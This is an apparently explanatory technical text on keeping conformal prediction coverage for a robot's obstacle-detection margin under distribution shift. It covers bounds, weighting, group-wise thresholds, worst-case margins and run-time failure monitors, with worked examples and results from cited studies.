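Rooms and sensors also change after calibration, for example when a family buys furniture or a camera lens gets scratched. Barber and colleagues tested how change over time affects coverage, using two and a half years of records of electricity transfers between two Australian states. With a target of 90%, standard conformal prediction covered 85.2% of the values in their original order and 89.9% after the researchers shuffled the records to make them exchangeable. In the original order, coverage was lowest around the middle of the period, when the transfers were noisier, and later recovered. For robots, *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect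 Bimanual Manipulator Failures* concludes that long deployments need thresholds that adapt or are refitted.

### How much coverage a shift can cost

Let P be the distribution of scores in the calibration rooms and Q the distribution of scores in the rooms where the robot works. The total variation distance between them, $d_{TV}(P,Q)$, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no scores in common. If the new room is independent of the calibration rooms, this distance limits the loss of coverage:

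1. The margin covers a room exactly when the room's score is at most q.
2. For any fixed q, "the score is at most q" is a single event, so its probabilities under P and Q differ by at most $d_{TV}(P,Q)$.
3. This is true for every q that calibration could return, so it is also true on average over calibration sets.
4. Average coverage under P is at least 1 − ε. Under Q it is therefore at least

$$1 - \varepsilon - d_{TV}(P,Q)$$

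*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) gives a version of this derivation. If coverage is 85% in the calibration rooms and the distance between the distributions for the calibration rooms and the rooms in use is 0.20, coverage in the rooms in use is only guaranteed to be at least 65%.

The same subtraction applies to the stricter guarantee for one particular calibration set. If an engineer is 99% confident that a margin covers 85% of rooms like the calibration rooms, they can be equally confident that it covers at least 65% of the rooms in use.

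The actual coverage may be much higher than 65%. In the example below, the margin is 0.75 m, and three possible sets of rooms in use are each 0.20 away from the calibration rooms. Within each row, the scores are spread in the same way.

| Score | Calibration rooms (%) | Rooms in use, case A (%) | Rooms in use, case B (%) | Rooms in use, case C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 m | 30 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
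| 0.25 to 0.5 m | 30 | 50 | 30 | 25 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 m | 25 | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| Above 0.75 m | 15 | 15 | 35 | 0 |
| Coverage | 85 | 85 | 65 | 100 |

Errors grow in case A, but no additional room has an error above the margin. Coverage falls to the lower limit only in case B, where the errors in a fifth of all rooms rise from just below the margin to above it.

The total variation distance also counts differences that have almost no effect on coverage. Suppose one laboratory rounds its scores to even numbers of centimetres and another rounds to odd numbers. The two sets of scores have no values in common, so the distance is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing, even if the rooms are identical. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (Paul and Kuchibhotla, 2026) gives bounds based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which for a margin is the largest difference between the two sets in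 the share of rooms that score at or below any one value. This distance is never larger than the total variation distance, and for the two laboratories it would be close to zero. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) found in simulations with normal distributions that the total variation bound was generally too weak compared with the measured coverage.

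Both distances are hard to use in practice because they require scores from the new rooms, and computing those scores requires ground truth. An engineer with enough labelled rooms to estimate either distance could instead count how many of them the margin covers. Paul and Kuchibhotla themselves call the practical usefulness of such corrections in conformal prediction debatable.

### A general bound with weights

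The basic bound assumes that all the calibration scores come from one distribution. This may be false if engineers collected the rooms over several years or in several buildings. Barber and colleagues proved a bound that makes no assumption about how the rooms are related. Let $U$ be the list of scores $U_1$ to $U_{N+1}$, and let $U^{(i)}$ be the same list after room i and the new room swap places. Then coverage is at least

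$$1 - \varepsilon - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{w}_i \, d_{TV}\big(U, U^{(i)}\big), \qquad \tilde{w}_i = \frac{w_i}{1 + w_1 + \dots + w_N}$$

The engineer chooses a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each calibration room, giving higher weights to rooms that are probably more like the new one. The new room has a weight of 1, and the margin follows from the weights as in hierarchical conformal prediction. If every weight is 1, the result is the ordinary margin, so the bound also applies to the standard method.

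The proof uses the fact that scores above the weighted threshold can carry at most a share ε of the total weight. If swapping room i with the new room barely changes the distribution of the list, the new room is about as likely as room i to have one of these high scores. If the rooms are exchangeable, a swap leaves the distribution unchanged, and the original guarantee holds whatever the weights.

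Suppose 300 of the 400 calibration rooms are three years old and 100 are recent. All the rooms are independent. The recent rooms come from the same distribution as the new room, and the old rooms come from a distribution at a distance of 0.20 from it. Swapping an old room with the new one changes two places in the list, so the distance between the original and swapped lists can be larger than 0.20, but Barber and colleagues show that it is at most 2 × 0.20 − 0.20² = 0.36.

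| Weight of each old room | Total weight of the calibration rooms | Largest possible loss of coverage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 27 |
| 0.2 | 160 | 13 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 |

Lower weights reduce the possible loss but leave less data for setting the margin, which often makes the margin wider. If every calibration room had a weight of 0, the margin would be infinite. The engineer has to choose the weights without looking at the calibration scores, but a rough idea of the shift is enough, such as expecting older rooms to be less relevant. The next section covers other weighting methods, which rely on a known shift.

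This bound is looser than the basic one in simple cases. For 400 independent rooms, each at a distance of 0.20 from the new room, it guarantees only 49%, compared with 65% for the basic bound.

The bound also shows that coverage can stay close to its target even when the data clearly violate exchangeability. Barber and colleagues describe a sequence of yes-or-no outcomes in which the probability of "yes" alternates between slightly below and slightly above one half. If it alternates between 49% and 51%, anyone with enough data could detect the pattern, but standard conformal prediction loses at most four percentage points of coverage. The loss is small because swapping any two outcomes barely changes the sequence's distribution.

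### Why the scores matter and not the images

A shift in the images affects coverage only if it changes the distribution of scores. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) states that applying the same function to two distributions cannot increase the total variation distance between them. With a fixed detector, a room's score is a function of the room, so the score distributions can't be further apart by this measure than the room distributions, and they may be much closer.

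Suppose a hotel repaints its white walls green. Every colour image changes, so the distance between the old and new images may be close to 1. But the Go1's detector uses only the positions of points in space. If the paint doesn't affect the depth readings, the boxes and scores stay the same, and so does the coverage. A robot whose detector uses colour might lose coverage in the same hotel.

Now suppose the hotel puts a glass table in 20% of its rooms. The images change only slightly, but a missed table can raise a room's score far above the margin. If the score exceeds the margin in every room with a glass table, and the margin still covers 85% of the other rooms, overall coverage falls to 68%.

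Barber and colleagues show that the two kinds of distance can clearly differ in a linear regression with a correct model, where the inputs may drift or depend on one another. Under mild conditions, the effect of a swap on the list of errors shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows, while its effect on the data can stay large.

### A failing group behind an acceptable average

Suppose 70% of the rooms in use resemble the calibration rooms and keep 85% coverage. The other 30% are of a new kind, and the margin covers only half of them. Overall coverage is

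$$0.7 \times 85\% + 0.3 \times 50\% = 74.5\%$$

This figure hides the fact that the margin works as intended in the familiar rooms but fails in half of the new kind. An engineer who had only this figure might conclude that the margin is slightly too small everywhere.

Average coverage can even meet the target while coverage in the new rooms stays at 50%. If the familiar rooms were so easy that the margin covered all of them, overall coverage would be exactly 85%. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) notes that high coverage in some cases can offset low coverage in others even without a shift.

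Leaving an unusual kind of room out of the calibration set can raise the failure rate far more than including it unnecessarily. If 10% of the rooms in use are of a new kind and the margin fails in all of them, the failure rate rises from 15% to 23.5%. If, however, 10% of the calibration rooms are of a kind the robot will never enter, the failure rate is at most 0.15/0.9, or 16.7%, as Barber and colleagues prove. With ε = 0.01 instead of 0.15, the two figures are 10.9% and 1.1%. When engineers are unsure whether to include a kind of room, including it is therefore the smaller risk to coverage, although it may widen the margin.

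Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, found failing groups when they tested classifiers that return a set of possible labels. The target was for each set to include the correct label 90% of the time. They set the thresholds on one collection of data and tested them on another, first with a single threshold for all categories and then with a separate threshold for each. The first three tests below used recordings of people's movements, and the others used images.

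| Change after calibration | Categories | Overall coverage, single threshold (%) | Weakest category, single threshold (%) | Weakest category, separate thresholds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different people | 60 | 88.1 | 69.9 | 77.2 |
| Different camera view | 60 | 92.4 | 80.3 | 87.5 |
| Different dataset and sensor | 5 | 50.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Noise added to photographs | 100 | 83.8 | 38.7 | 66.9 |
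| Clip art to photographs | 65 | 98.1 | 19.2 | 86.4 |
| Sketches to photographs | 345 | 97.2 | 45.6 | 61.7 |

In the clip-art test, overall coverage was well above the target, but the sets included the correct label for only 19.2% of the images in one category. Separate thresholds largely solved this problem, but they made almost no difference when the sensor changed. In the sketch test, they helped the weakest category but reduced average coverage in the weakest tenth of categories from 86.9% to 78.0%, and the average set grew from about 5 labels to 14. Han and colleagues point out that the thresholds from the old data alone are not enough to predict which of these outcomes will occur.

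### One home and a fleet of homes

Even without a shift, 85% coverage means something different to a company than to a household. If a company sells 10,000 robots to homes drawn from the calibration distribution, the guarantee allows about 1,500 of those homes to contain a misdetection. The company can treat this as a 15% failure rate, but a household is affected only by whether the margin covers its own home.

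If the missed obstacle is a table leg between the charging dock and the kitchen, the robot may pass it every day. If a 15% risk were spread evenly over homes and days, every household would have about one bad day a week. If the same risk were concentrated in 1,500 of 10,000 homes, those households could have bad days every day and the others none.

A larger calibration set doesn't solve this problem, because it only brings coverage closer to 85%. Lowering ε to 0.01 would reduce the number of affected homes to about 100, but the misdetection could still recur daily in each of them.

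Rearranging furniture increases the share of homes that will eventually have a misdetection. If every household rearranged its furniture monthly, and each arrangement independently had a 15% chance of a misdetection, 86% of homes would have at least one misdetection within a year. Arrangements in the same home share most of their furniture, so the real figure is probably between 15% and 86%.

If coverage has fallen because the company now sells to a different kind of home, engineers can restore it to 85% by recalibrating on a sample of those homes. But they can't tell whether the margin is large enough in one particular home without measuring the errors there.

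### What unlabelled images can't reveal

Even thousands of images recorded in a new building don't show on their own how often the robot's margin fails. In one office, every gap between the walls may be an open doorway, while in another, some gaps contain glass that the sensors don't register, as in the example of concept shift. The recordings and predicted boxes can be the same in both offices even though the errors differ, so more recordings of the same kind would not help to tell the offices apart.

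Han and colleagues prove a general version of this for classifiers. They assume that an engineer has unlimited labelled data from the old place and unlimited unlabelled data from the new one. They construct two worlds that both fit all of these data but require different thresholds for the same category. A method that uses no labels from the new place must behave identically in both worlds, so to reach its target in both, it has to return unnecessarily large sets in one.

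For example, suppose a classifier labels each gap "open", "glass" or both, and must include "glass" for at least 85% of the gaps that contain glass. Gaps with glass and a visible frame make up 10% of all gaps. Another 10% have no visible frame, and the classifier assigns glass a low probability there. In the first world, all of these frameless gaps are open, and in the second, they all contain glass.

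In the second world, half of the glass is frameless. Even if the method finds all the framed glass, it must include "glass" for 70% of the frameless gaps to reach 85%. It must therefore do the same in the first world, where all of those labels are wrong. A robot that avoids possible glass would then needlessly stay out of 7% of all gaps.

The only obstacle to calibrating for new rooms is the lack of labels from them, so collecting those labels solves the problem. The impossibility result for individual scans, by contrast, applies even when engineers have labelled data from the right distribution.

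An assumption about the shift can also make up for a lack of labels from the new place. Under covariate shift, for example, the same reading is equally likely to mean glass in the old and new places, so labelled data from the old place would show how likely it is to mean glass in the new one. But unlabelled recordings can't confirm that the assumption is true.

Unlabelled data can sometimes be used to bound the loss of coverage. Correia and Louizos use the fact that a classifier scores every label on its list, and the correct label's score must be one of these. The lowest and highest scores for each input therefore bound the unknown distribution of the correct labels' scores, and the loss of coverage averaged over all values of ε. These bounds can be loose, and the approach is hard to apply to a box margin because a missed obstacle could be almost anywhere in the room.

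### How many labels the new place requires

Han and colleagues also calculated how many labelled examples from the new place are needed to set a separate threshold for each of K categories. In their method, called a "target audit", an engineer sorts the new scores in each category and picks one as that category's threshold. Each is chosen high enough that all K thresholds are valid at once, with a stated confidence.

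Their theorem says that the number of labels needed to estimate every threshold to within a tolerance t grows in proportion to

$$\frac{K \log K}{t^2}$$

This assumes that the confidence level is fixed and that scores near each threshold are not too sparse. The theorem also gives a matching lower limit, so in the hardest cases no method that fixes the number of labels per category in advance can succeed with fewer, apart from a constant factor. Halving the tolerance requires four times as many labels. The factor K appears because each category has its own threshold, and log K appears because all the thresholds must be right at the same time.

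If a category has too few labels, the audit returns an infinite threshold, which is valid but useless. The smallest number of labels per category that gives a finite threshold is

$$m = \left\lceil \frac{\log(\delta/2K)}{\log(1-\varepsilon)} \right\rceil$$

where δ is the accepted chance that any threshold is too low or, in the full theorem, too far above the ideal one. For 60 categories, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, m is 74, or 4,440 labels in total. The same formula can be applied to kinds of room. For ten kinds, with ε = 0.15 and 99% confidence, an engineer would need 47 labelled rooms of each kind.

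Calibrating on a few local labels can work less well than using a large amount of old data. In the test with different people, Han and colleagues compared ordinary calibration on new labels with separate thresholds set on the old data. With 19 new labels per category, average coverage in the weakest tenth of categories was 75.7%, compared with 79.3% for the old thresholds. The new labels gave better results only when there were at least about 42 per category. The audit's stronger guarantee led to larger sets. With 79 labels per category, they were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary calibration on the same labels, and with 149 they were 2.3 times as large. These tests involved no navigating robot, so the figures may be quite different for a margin around obstacles.

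If engineers label examples in the order they arrive, they must label many to get enough from a rare category. In a simulation with 345 categories, each category needed 91 labels for a finite threshold. When the most common category was ten times as frequent as the rarest, drawing 345 × 91 examples at random still left 59% of the thresholds infinite. If one kind of room makes up 2% of a robot's workplaces, engineers would have to label about 2,350 rooms on average to obtain 47 of that kind.

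## Adjusting the margin for a known or bounded shift

Labelling dozens of rooms of every kind in each new place is expensive. Engineers can instead keep the old calibration rooms and adjust the margin, if they make an assumption about the shift. They might assume that they know how much more or less common each kind of room has become, that rooms which look alike produce similar errors, or only that the shift stays below some limit. Each assumption leads to a different method, which requires a quantity that engineers must obtain before the robot enters an unfamiliar home.

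### Weighting the calibration rooms

Engineers can reweight the scores of whole rooms the same way they reweight those of viewpoints, for example if cluttered rooms are more common in use than in the calibration set. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a method with a guarantee under covariate shift.

1. For each calibration room, divide the probability of its sensor data in use by their probability in calibration. This ratio is the room's weight, $w_i$.
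2. Compute the new room's weight in the same way and treat its unknown score as infinite.
3. Divide every weight by the total of all N + 1 weights.
4. Set q to the smallest score for which the scores at or below it carry at least 1 − ε of the weight.

The proof differs from the original only in the step that uses exchangeability. Suppose someone lists the N + 1 rooms without saying which is new. Each room is equally likely to be the new one if there is no shift, but under a shift, a room that is five times as common in use as in calibration is five times as likely to be the new one as a room that is equally common in both. The weights from step 3 equal these probabilities, so average coverage in the new place is again at least 1 − ε.

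Suppose 360 of the 400 calibration rooms are tidy and 40 are cluttered, but half of the rooms in use are cluttered. The shares change as they did for the distant and close-range readings, so the weights are again 0.56 for tidy rooms and 5 for cluttered ones.

| Kind of room | Calibration rooms | Weight of each | Rooms scoring above 0.75 m | Rooms scoring above 1.2 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 360 | 0.56 | 36 | 9 |
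| Cluttered | 40 | 5 | 23 | 10 |

The ordinary margin is the 341st score, 0.75 m. It covers 90% of the tidy rooms but only 42.5% of the cluttered ones, so if the rooms in use behave like the sample, it covers about 66% of them. The rooms scoring above 1.2 m have a total weight of 55. A cluttered new room adds 5, which makes 60 out of 405, or 14.8%. If a cluttered room scores exactly 1.2 m, any smaller margin would exceed the 15% limit, so the weighted margin is 1.2 m. It covers 97.5% of the tidy rooms and 75% of the cluttered ones, or about 86% of the rooms in use. Weighting restores average coverage, but a quarter of the cluttered rooms still contain an obstacle that the margin doesn't cover.

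The weighted margin is also less certain, because half of the weight now rests on 40 rooms. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{400^2}{1111} = 144$$

The standard deviation of a margin's coverage across calibration sets is about three percentage points with 144 rooms and 1.8 with 400. Tibshirani and colleagues checked the rule by running the ordinary method with only $\hat n$ calibration points. Its coverage varied almost exactly as much as the weighted method's did with the full sample.

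### Estimating the weights

The method needs only the ratio of a depth scan's probability in the new place to its probability in the calibration place, up to a constant factor. The individual probabilities are unknown, but Tibshirani and colleagues estimated the ratio by training a classifier to predict which of the two places unlabelled data came from. If the classifier gives a room a probability p of coming from the new place, the room's weight is p/(1 − p). A room that is equally likely to come from either place gets a weight of 1, and a room with p = 0.9 gets a weight of 9.

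They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with five input variables and a coverage target of 90%. After they resampled the test data to create a shift, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of cases. The weighted method covered 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones.

This was a favourable test, because the inputs had only five dimensions and one of the two classifiers could represent the shift exactly. The other, a random forest, sometimes gave a probability p of 1 that a point came from the shifted data. That would have given the point an infinite weight, so the researchers capped p at 0.99.

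A depth image has many thousands of dimensions. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) explains that classifiers tend to produce extreme weights when there are many dimensions or when the two sets of data barely overlap. A few examples then largely determine the margin. The paper bounds the error in coverage by the sum of two main parts, one for the remaining mismatch between the weighted data and the new data, and one that shrinks as the effective sample size $\hat n$ grows. At 99% confidence, the second part is about $6.5/\sqrt{\hat n}$. For an effective sample of 144 rooms this is 54 percentage points, and reducing it to five points would take about 17,000. The bound is much larger than the likely error, so it explains why concentrated weights are harmful but can't certify a margin from a few hundred rooms.

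Their own method skips the classifier. It chooses weights, each below a fixed cap, so that the weighted calibration inputs match the new inputs as closely as possible. A selective version gives no prediction for new inputs that resemble nothing in the calibration set. In tests on molecular properties, the approach reduced the gap between actual and target coverage by more than half compared with existing methods. A robot using the selective version would have no margin in rooms unlike any in the calibration set, and would have to stop or ask for help there.

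Weights are much easier to estimate if the shift only changes how common a few known groups are, as with the tidy and cluttered rooms. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Bhattacharyya and Barber, 2024) studies this case. The engineer needs to know each group's share of the rooms where the robot is used, but doesn't need a model of what the rooms look like.

Coverage can still fall if the assumed shares are wrong. Suppose the engineer assumes that half of the rooms in use are cluttered, but the true share is 80%. A general bound that Bhattacharyya and Barber quote limits the loss of coverage to half the average error in the weights, so the loss here can be at most 30 percentage points. The margin of 1.2 m would cover 79.5% of rooms, about seven points less than the 86% it covers when the shares are right.

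### When weights can't help

No weight can make up for a kind of room that is missing from the sample. The ratio in step 1 would require dividing by zero, and the guarantee of Tibshirani and colleagues explicitly excludes this case. Bhattacharyya and Barber treat every score in a missing group as infinite. If the missing kind makes up 10% of rooms in use, the margin has to cover 94.4% of the other rooms (85/90) to reach 85% overall. If it makes up more than 15%, the margin is infinite. This method protects the robot only if the engineer knows that the missing kind exists and includes it in the list.

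Weighting also fails when the relation between the sensor data and the error changes. Suppose the cluttered rooms in use look like those in the sample, but more of them contain a glass table that the depth camera doesn't register. The weight of 5 then applies to scores from rooms with fewer glass tables. If the share of cluttered rooms scoring above 1.2 m rises from a quarter to a half, coverage falls from 86% to 74%. The classifier can't detect this change because the depth images look the same. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe similar weights for label shift, based on how common each correct answer is, but these also assume that part of the relation between inputs and answers stays the same.

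A company that collects unlabelled recordings from many customers' homes could estimate the ratio for its customers as a whole, but one unfamiliar home doesn't provide enough data. A classifier trained to distinguish that home's rooms from the 400 calibration rooms could separate them perfectly using the wallpaper or floor plan, and the resulting weights wouldn't help estimate perception errors. Before the robot's first visit, there are no recordings of the home, so the weights have to come from other homes the engineer believes are similar.

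### A separate margin for each kind of observation

The engineer in the example could also calibrate the two kinds of room separately. The margin for tidy rooms would be the 307th smallest of their 360 scores, which is at most 0.75 m. The margin for cluttered rooms would be the 35th smallest of their 40 scores, which is more than 1.2 m. Each margin is valid for its own kind of room, so the engineer doesn't need to know how common each kind is. Bhattacharyya and Barber note that this guarantee is stronger than the one from weighting but needs fairly large groups.

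OCULAR, Marques and Berenson's method for predicting a robot's next position on surfaces such as ice, learns the groups from camera data. It calibrates the motion model rather than obstacle detection. Where the robot is likely to slide further than expected, OCULAR enlarges the region predicted to contain its next position.

1. Software projects the camera's depth readings and surface labels onto the ground, producing a small map of the area ahead. It marks the space behind obstacles as unknown.
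2. A neural network called an encoder compresses this map, in the main experiments to six numbers. It learns to do this by training with a second network that reconstructs the map from those numbers.
3. The software adds the robot's velocity and its planned acceleration but leaves out its position, so the result isn't tied to one building.
4. A decision tree divides these inputs into groups, choosing each split so that the motion model's errors within a group are similar. The encoder and tree use 70% of the calibration data.
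5. The remaining 30% sets a separate conformal threshold for each group.

When the robot is in use, the tree assigns each new observation to a group, and that group's threshold sets the size of the predicted region.

Marques and Berenson tested OCULAR on a simulated robot in four maps of corridors with normal and slippery floors. The motion model was correct only for normal floors. For each test map, they calibrated OCULAR on the other three. For comparison, they calibrated a single threshold and LUCCa, an earlier method that groups data by the robot's position, on the test map itself. The target coverage was 90%, and the ranges below span the results from the four maps.

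| Method | Uses data from the test map | Coverage, normal floor (%) | Coverage, slippery floor (%) | Runs completed without collision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | No | 89.9–90.0 | 6.4 | 0–33 |
| Single threshold | Yes | 100.0 | 61.8–71.6 | 0 |
| LUCCa | Yes | 90.6–91.4 | 93.4–93.9 | 100 |
| OCULAR without camera data | No | 100.0 | 88.9–90.7 | 100 |
| OCULAR | No | 90.5–91.2 | 91.0–93.8 | 100 |

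The single threshold was too small on slippery floors and far too large on normal ones, where its regions were 40 to 53 times the smallest size that would have reached 90% coverage. Every plan the robot considered then appeared to end in a collision, so the planner couldn't distinguish safe plans from unsafe ones. OCULAR's regions on normal floors were at most 5% larger than that smallest size. Without camera data, they were about 60 times as large, because the tree couldn't distinguish the two floors. In a more realistic simulation of snowy roads, OCULAR covered between 90.1% and 91.0% of next positions on ice, again without data from the test map.

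These results show that a threshold learned in one place can work in another if the robot can recognise the conditions that cause the error. But all four maps had the same two surfaces, with the same slipperiness. The guarantee assumes that each new movement is exchangeable with those in the calibration data, so the robot must have driven on ice before it can have a valid threshold for ice. The calibration sets held between 176,000 and 242,000 movements, but these came from only three maps.

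The guarantee covers one step at a time, and Marques and Berenson claim no guarantee for longer plans. They also report that some settings of the encoder and tree produced poor groups and too little coverage. OCULAR assumes that the robot detects every obstacle correctly, whereas a margin like the Go1's must account for detection errors.

An engineer could use the same design for obstacles by grouping rooms according to, for example, the view from the doorway. The engineer would set the groups and margins before the robot reached an unfamiliar home, which is an advantage over weighting. However, a decision tree assigns every input to one of its groups, including inputs unlike any in the calibration data. A depth sensor might get few readings in a glass-walled conservatory, and the tree might then group it with nearly empty rooms, which have the smallest margin.

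### A margin for the worst shift within a limit

An engineer who can't describe the shift may still be willing to assume a limit on its size. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that maintains coverage for every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration distribution. The distance can be one of several statistical measures, including total variation distance.

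A shift at a total variation distance of ρ can lower coverage by at most ρ, so the engineer can compensate by raising the coverage target by ρ before calibrating. With ε = 0.15 and ρ = 0.10, the margin must cover 95% of rooms like the calibration rooms so that at least 85% are still covered after the worst possible shift. The table shows which of 400 scores this higher target selects. The last column uses the earlier example of missed objects, in which 32 of the 400 rooms scored at least 2 m and the others scored at most 0.75 m.

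| Largest distance allowed for, ρ | Required coverage in calibration rooms (%) | Score to use | Margin in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 341st | At most 0.75 m |
| 0.05 | 90 | 361st | At most 0.75 m |
| 0.10 | 95 | 381st | At least 2 m |
| 0.14 | 99 | 397th | At least 2 m |
| 0.15 | 100 | None | Infinite |

At ρ = 0.15, the shift could move 15% of rooms to scores of any size, and those rooms alone could account for the whole allowed failure rate. No finite margin is guaranteed to cover any fixed share of those rooms, however small.

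A worst-case margin can be far more cautious than a weighted one. When the share of cluttered rooms rose from 10% to 50%, the share of rooms scoring at most 0.75 m fell from 85% to 66%. The total variation distance between the two score distributions was therefore at least 0.19, and a worst-case margin would be infinite. An engineer who knew the shares of cluttered rooms could use the weighted margin of 1.2 m.

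Total variation also treats a small change in a score like a large one. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, use two limits instead of one. In terms of room scores, the shift may change every score by up to a distance λ, and it may then change a share ρ of the scores by any amount. The worst-case margin is

$$q_{\text{worst}} = \text{Quantile}(1-\varepsilon+\rho) + \lambda$$

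where the quantile comes from the calibration distribution. A shift that raises every score by λ calls for a margin larger by λ, and the part that moves scores arbitrarily calls for a higher quantile, as before. With λ = 0.10 m and ρ = 0.05, the engineer would take roughly the 361st of 400 scores and add 10 cm. The researchers also give a small correction for the limited sample, which here selects the 362nd score.

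For the two laboratories that round identical scores to even and odd centimetres, the total variation distance is 1, but λ = 1 cm and ρ = 0 describe the whole difference, so the margin grows by only a centimetre. Slight wear of a camera lens might similarly change most scores by a few centimetres. If the wear also makes the detector miss a chair in some rooms, those rooms count towards ρ, because their scores may rise by metres.

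Aolaritei and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers, where the margin is a threshold that decides which labels to include. Their method kept its coverage when they added noise to the images and changed some of the labels, while ordinary conformal prediction lost coverage. They knew the share of changed labels because they had set it. Their theory converts the pixel noise into a limit on the change in scores by multiplying it by a constant that bounds how quickly the score can change. That constant was too large to be useful, so they replaced it with a factor of 2, which worked in their tests.

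They had no such knowledge for a third test, which used photographs of wild animals from cameras in new locations. They tried a range of values for λ and ρ and found combinations that gave 90% coverage. The best combinations gave sets of about seven labels out of 182. They needed the correct labels from the new locations to find these combinations, and they leave estimating the two limits automatically to future work.

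### Generating calibration data for the current conditions

A smaller limit is enough if the calibration data already resemble the current conditions. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use this to plan a vehicle's path among moving agents, such as pedestrians and other cars. They assume that an observable quantity, such as traffic density or visibility, indicates which distribution the agents' behaviour comes from.

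1. Before deployment, the engineer records how far agents stray from their predicted paths under a range of conditions.
2. A diffusion model, a neural network that generates data by gradually removing noise, learns how the prediction errors depend on the observable quantity.
3. In use, the vehicle measures this quantity and generates synthetic errors for its current value.
4. Conformal prediction computes a margin from the synthetic errors and adds an allowance for the difference between them and real ones.
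5. The planner keeps the vehicle outside the enlarged regions around the agents and replans at each step.

Each nonconformity score is the largest scaled prediction error over all agents and times, just as the Go1's score is the largest over all positions. The margin therefore holds for a whole run with probability at least 1 − ε if the allowance is large enough and the planner can always find a path.

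In the simulation, a vehicle drove along a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. The researchers created ten environments in which the obstacles headed for increasingly different goals. They trained the diffusion model on five and held out the other five. The observable quantity was the obstacles' average sideways speed over a short initial period.

The versions with an allowance reached the 90% coverage target and near-perfect safety in all ten environments. Margins from one fixed set of calibration data led to frequent safety violations when the vehicle planned its whole path at the start. Synthetic data without the allowance also led to some violations. Replanning at each step reduced collisions even when coverage was too low. With 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors, each planning step took less than half a second.

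The test was easy in some respects. Four of the five unseen environments lay between environments in the training data, and sideways speed distinguished the ten environments almost perfectly. The simulation also gave the vehicle the obstacles' positions, so it didn't test whether a camera would detect them.

For a home robot, the observable quantity might be the amount of clutter. But if the robot measures clutter with its own detector, a room full of objects it misses will seem tidy, and the robot will generate calibration data for a tidy room. Brightness avoids this problem because the camera can measure it without detecting objects, but it reveals little about glass tables or unfamiliar furniture.

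Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the size of the shift without prior knowledge. They estimate the allowance from a small set of real errors recorded under the current conditions. If there are none, they combine errors from the most similar conditions on record, which assumes that nothing important changes in between. For indoor obstacles, an engineer could measure how much the scores differed between homes in previous cities and use the largest difference as the limit. That would be evidence about the next city, but the difference there could still be larger.

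Such a limit also describes homes in general rather than any particular home. A single room has a single score, and the total variation distance between that value and a continuous distribution of scores is 1. The worst-case margin for one particular home would therefore be infinite, even if the home were ordinary.

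## Detecting a shift and responding while the robot runs

Engineers can't know before the first visit how hard a particular home will be for the robot's perception, but the robot can look for signs of trouble once it is there. A run-time monitor is a program that does this alongside the perception model:

1. It computes a score for how unfamiliar the current images or movements are.
2. It compares the score with a threshold, which engineers usually set using runs that went well.
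3. If the score exceeds the threshold, the robot slows down, stops, looks again from another position or asks a person for help.

A monitor may check each image separately, check a whole run, or look for gradual change over many runs. A black image from a failed camera is obvious at once, while slow lens wear may only show up over weeks.

### Single images

*InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) adds a monitor to navigation policies, neural networks that turn camera images directly into movements. Such a network first compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and *InFeR* retrains it to keep these numbers as close to a standard bell curve as the task allows. Images unlike the training data tend to produce numbers further from the curve, and this difference is the unfamiliarity score. A second technique marks the parts of the image that contributed most to the score. If they are on the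 right, the robot turns left, and vice versa. Otherwise, it backs up along its path, and after several unsuccessful attempts it asks for help.

The training data were 30 hours of indoor and outdoor driving by a human operator. In tests on a four-legged robot, with 20 trials for each kind of failure, one version of the monitor detected every blacked-out camera, every dead end and every cluttered spot where the robot had got stuck. It also detected 90% of obstacles, such as people, that suddenly appeared close by. The robot then responded correctly in 95% of trials with dead ends, 75% with cluttered spots and 85% with sudden obstacles. When it chose its recovery movements at random, these figures fell to 75%, 55% and 55%.

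The paper plots false alarms as curves but gives no rate for these trials. In one example, ordinary chairs and tables set off the alarm too early. The threshold's guarantee is also weaker than the paper suggests. The researchers cut their recordings into segments and argue that the segments are exchangeable because they don't overlap. But segments from one recording share a building and its lighting, and a new building may raise the scores of all segments recorded there.

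These policies don't draw boxes around obstacles, so the monitor can't detect missing boxes. The detector's confidence scores can't reveal them either, because a missed object often has no score. *TRIM* (2026) instead monitors a lidar detector's internal activity over a sequence of scans, whereas earlier monitors treated each scan separately. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) trains a monitor to predict when a detector will miss a person. The monitor uses a large general-purpose vision model, so it can detect some misses even when the detector's internal features look normal. Monitors trained to detect missed furniture in homes seem to be rare.

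### Whole runs

A world model is a network that predicts what a robot's sensors will record next. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* describes one trained only on normal runs of a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre. The model also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. A monitor scores each run by its highest smoothed uncertainty and flags the run if the score exceeds a threshold. With a threshold meant to pass 85% of normal runs, it flagged 95.1% of failed runs and 12.1% of normal ones.

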